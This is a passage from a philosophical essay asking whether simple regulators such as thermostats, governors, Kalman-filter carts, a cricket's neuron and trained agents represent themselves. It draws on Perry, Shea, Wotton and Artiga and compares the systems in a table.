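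Carruthers has argued that humans know their own minds through the same theory of mind that they apply to other people. Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, find this implausible for people who are sitting still, with no behaviour of their own to interpret. They cite an experiment that asked people whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order, and then how they had worked it out. People reported running through part of the alphabet, and their reaction times rose with the number of letters they said they had recalled.

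Nichols and Stich propose a separate monitoring mechanism that reports a belief by copying its content into the form "I believe that …". A programmer could give a thermostat this mechanism with one line of code that turns the record "room 18 °C" into "I record that the room is at 18 °C". The output is about the content of another state and contains the word "I", but McCarthy would have said that it adds nothing unless something uses it.

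Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, suggest what explicit representations of one's own states might be used for. They distinguish a system of metacognition that controls processing within one person from another that allows people to share metacognitive representations. If two people looking for a ship disagree about where it is, they do better to follow the one who is surer, so each has to tell the other how sure they are. The proposal explains why people would need explicit representations of their own states even though a reward signal can function without any. Devices can also need to share how uncertain their readings are. If a thermometer in the hall reads 20 °C with a variance of 1 and another reads 18 °C with a variance of 4, they can exchange their readings and variances and calculate a combined estimate of 19.6 °C.

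### Representing oneself as oneself

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. *The Philosopher and the Beetle* (Wotton, 2024) uses the story to distinguish a belief about a person who happens to be oneself from a belief about oneself as oneself. Perry did something about his sack only when he came to have the second kind of belief.

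Perry also argued that a thought can concern something that no part of it stands for. He imagined Z-land, whose inhabitants never travel and have no idea of anywhere else. When they think "it is raining", the thought is true only if it is raining in Z-land, but nothing in it refers to Z-land, because their situation leaves no other place it could be about. The same may hold for much of what an animal represents about itself. When an animal sees a cup to the left, the cup is to the left of the animal, but the animal need not appear in the content of its perception.

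The philosopher Kristina Musholt calls information of this kind implicitly self-related, and contrasts it with explicit self-representation, in which the subject appears in the content. On her account, explicit self-representation develops as a creature learns to tell itself apart from others and to understand that they have their own perspectives. The cart's filter is in the same position as the Z-landers. It has only ever received commands and readings from one cart, so it does not need a state that means "this cart is mine".

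Wotton takes from Perry the idea of a "self-notion", which lies between the two. A self-notion is a mental representation that contains only information from sources that normally concern the agent itself, and that guides actions that normally affect the agent itself. Eating is such an action, since it normally feeds the one who eats. A laptop comes close to having a self-notion, since it uses a reading from a sensor wired to its own battery to dim its own screen. The definition excludes the laptop because it requires an agent and a mental representation, but these are the terms in dispute.

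Wotton then argues that, on a standard version of predictive processing, even a beetle would represent itself explicitly. That version identifies attention with giving more weight to error signals that are likely to be reliable. An agent with a self-notion makes errors about itself and has to weight those too, so it attends to itself. An agent explicitly represents whatever it attends to. He finds this consequence surprising and lists the possible responses: accepting it, giving up the theory of attention, giving up Perry's theory, or denying that every self-organising system is an agent of the right kind.

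The cart's filter is a reason to doubt the theory of attention. The filter weights each mismatch by reliability, and engineers can easily add a routine that revises its noise estimates from the readings. If that were attention, a cart with this routine would attend to its own position.

The practical part of first-person thought is also easy to build. Suppose ten carts share a track, and a central computer broadcasts all ten positions. Each cart stores the number of the entry it reads. If someone types 8 into cart 7, cart 7 will steer by cart 8's position. Like Perry in the supermarket, it then receives accurate information about itself but doesn't use it as its own. It could correct the mistake by moving 2 m and switching to the entry that changed by 2 m. The echo-trained agents without labelled slots distinguish their own tokens from their partner's in a similar way.

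If first-person content requires only the right link between information and action, a fleet of carts can have it. If it requires a concept of oneself as one subject among others, it excludes the thermostat, but also beetles and probably young infants, which may well represent some of their own states. A creature can represent its own thirst without representing it as its own. The stronger requirement therefore picks out the most demanding kind of self-representation and leaves open whether simpler regulators have a simpler kind.

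### Accuracy that explains success

In a later book (2018), Shea identifies representation by a pattern of explanation. Representing things correctly explains why a system's behaviour succeeds, and misrepresenting them explains why it fails. People with delusions, for instance, run into difficulties partly because they are so wrong about the world. He contrasts this with behaviour after a brain lesion, where the explanation concerns the vehicles of representation and not their contents.

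Pain and Mann explain why such an account needs a relation to something outside the signal. A rat that presses a lever for food cannot respond to the lever directly, only to signals inside its head. If responding to the signals brings more food than ignoring them, something about how the signals relate to the lever must explain the difference.

Many simple devices do well by this standard. The match between the coil and the room's temperature explains why a house stays warm, and the mismatch caused by a candle under the thermostat explains why it gets cold. The cricket's inhibiting neuron fires when its wings close, and this match in timing explains why the animal can still hear other males. When the cart's designer entered a noise variance of 2 for a sensor whose real variance was 8, the filter's average squared error was 2.5, whereas the correct figure would have given 1.6. The sensor's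 variance is a fact about part of the cart itself, and the cart does better when the figure for it is accurate.

Anthony Chemero's question about the governor applies here too, since the governor's equations predict every success and failure without a term for whether the arm angle corresponds to the engine speed. Shea could answer that the equations leave out what the failures have in common. A slipping belt, a bent arm and a seized collar all disturb the engine because the angle no longer corresponds to the speed.

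The more serious objection is that a match can explain success where nothing represents anything. Whether a key opens a lock depends on whether the heights of its teeth fit the pins. A theory can exclude the key by requiring that something use the state in place of direct contact with the thing it matches. Pain and Mann's theory requires this, since their receiver uses a signal to cope with a state it cannot detect. But the requirement does not exclude a phone that saves its data and shuts down when its gauge shows an almost empty battery. The phone succeeds because the gauge is accurate, and the battery is its own however we draw the boundary.

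### Seven systems compared

The table applies these conditions to one state of each system: the thermostat's coil, the governor's arm angle, the integrator's stored value together with the error that adjusts it, the filter's estimate together with its mismatch and variance, the heating controller's alarm, the firing of the cricket's neuron, and the agent's hidden state. "Disputed" means the answer depends on how one reads the condition or the device.

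| System | Works with the loop open | Registers its own mistakes | Represents a representation | First-personal | Accuracy explains success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off thermostat | No | No | No | No | Disputed: the match to the room explains steady warmth, but a plain causal story does too |
| Watt's governor | No | No | No | No | Disputed: the match to the speed explains steady running, but the equations do not need it |
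| Integral controller | Disputed: the stored value outlasts the sensor, but cannot follow a changing leak | No | Disputed: the error corrects the stored value, but only by way of the room | No | Disputed: the match explains exact control, but the leak lies mostly outside the system |
| Filter with efference copy | Yes | Disputed: it corrects mismatches, but cannot tell its own error from the sensor's | Disputed: the mismatch concerns a prediction, but its function comes from a designer | No | Yes |
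| Sensor-fault detector | Disputed: its model of the house could run without the sensor, but the alarm could not | Yes | Disputed: the alarm may concern what the reading means or only the hardware | No | Disputed: the alarm helps only if someone acts on it |
| Cricket's inhibiting neuron | Disputed: it fires without wing movement or sound, but nothing calculates with it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Echo-trained agent | Disputed: it keeps a trace of its token, but only until the echo returns | Disputed: it registers a damaged message, not a mistake about itself | Disputed: it may compare tokens without regard to meaning | Disputed: it can separate its tokens from its partner's, but may do so by simple matching | Disputed: the echo lets it repair messages, but agents without one do almost as well |

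The cricket's neuron evolved, but it meets fewer of these conditions than the filter or the fault detector, which people designed. Adding a requirement that the function not be derived removes the first five rows and keeps the cricket. On Dretske's view, the trained agent may stay as well. None of the five conditions alone separates the cases this way. They concern what a state does, while whether its function is derived depends on where the state came from, so a theorist who relies on both needs to defend both.

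### The liberal view

All of this assumes that a theory is wrong if it implies that a thermostat has representations. The philosopher Marc Artiga does not think that finding representations in unexpected places counts against a theory. He defends what he calls liberal representationalism, the view that even very simple organisms have representations. Pain and Mann quote Shea's doubt that intuitions about the content of states below the level of the whole person are reliable at all, and prefer to ask which notions of content help scientists explain behaviour. Shea's doubt applies to the third premise of the argument by counterexample, that a thermostat does not represent itself, because that premise rests mainly on intuition.

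A liberal view of representation need not count everything as representing. A state represents something only if it could be wrong, which excludes the states of bricks and stones. It also excludes a puddle's width, which has no function it could fail to perform. A thermostat's low-battery warning does have a function. It is about the thermostat itself, and it can be false, for example when the battery is new but the contacts are dirty. On the liberal view, the thermostat therefore represents one of its own states in a minimal way. This would not make it conscious, and anyone who explains consciousness by self-representation would have to say how much more is needed.

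Some of the evidence fits the idea that representing and regulating differ by degree. A Kalman filter, for example, can rely more or less on its own predictions. Seth and colleagues make a similar point about models. Researchers may start by treating a description as a convenient tool, then add claims about the actual mechanism until they are entitled to say more about what the system contains. Seth and colleagues see no single step at which a useful description becomes a claim about reality.

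Other differences look less gradual. No improvement to a thermostat's coil will produce a state about the coil's accuracy, but adding a second thermometer and a circuit to compare the two will produce one in a single step. So a liberal can hold that each ability comes in degrees once a system has it, and still accept that some systems lack it altogether.
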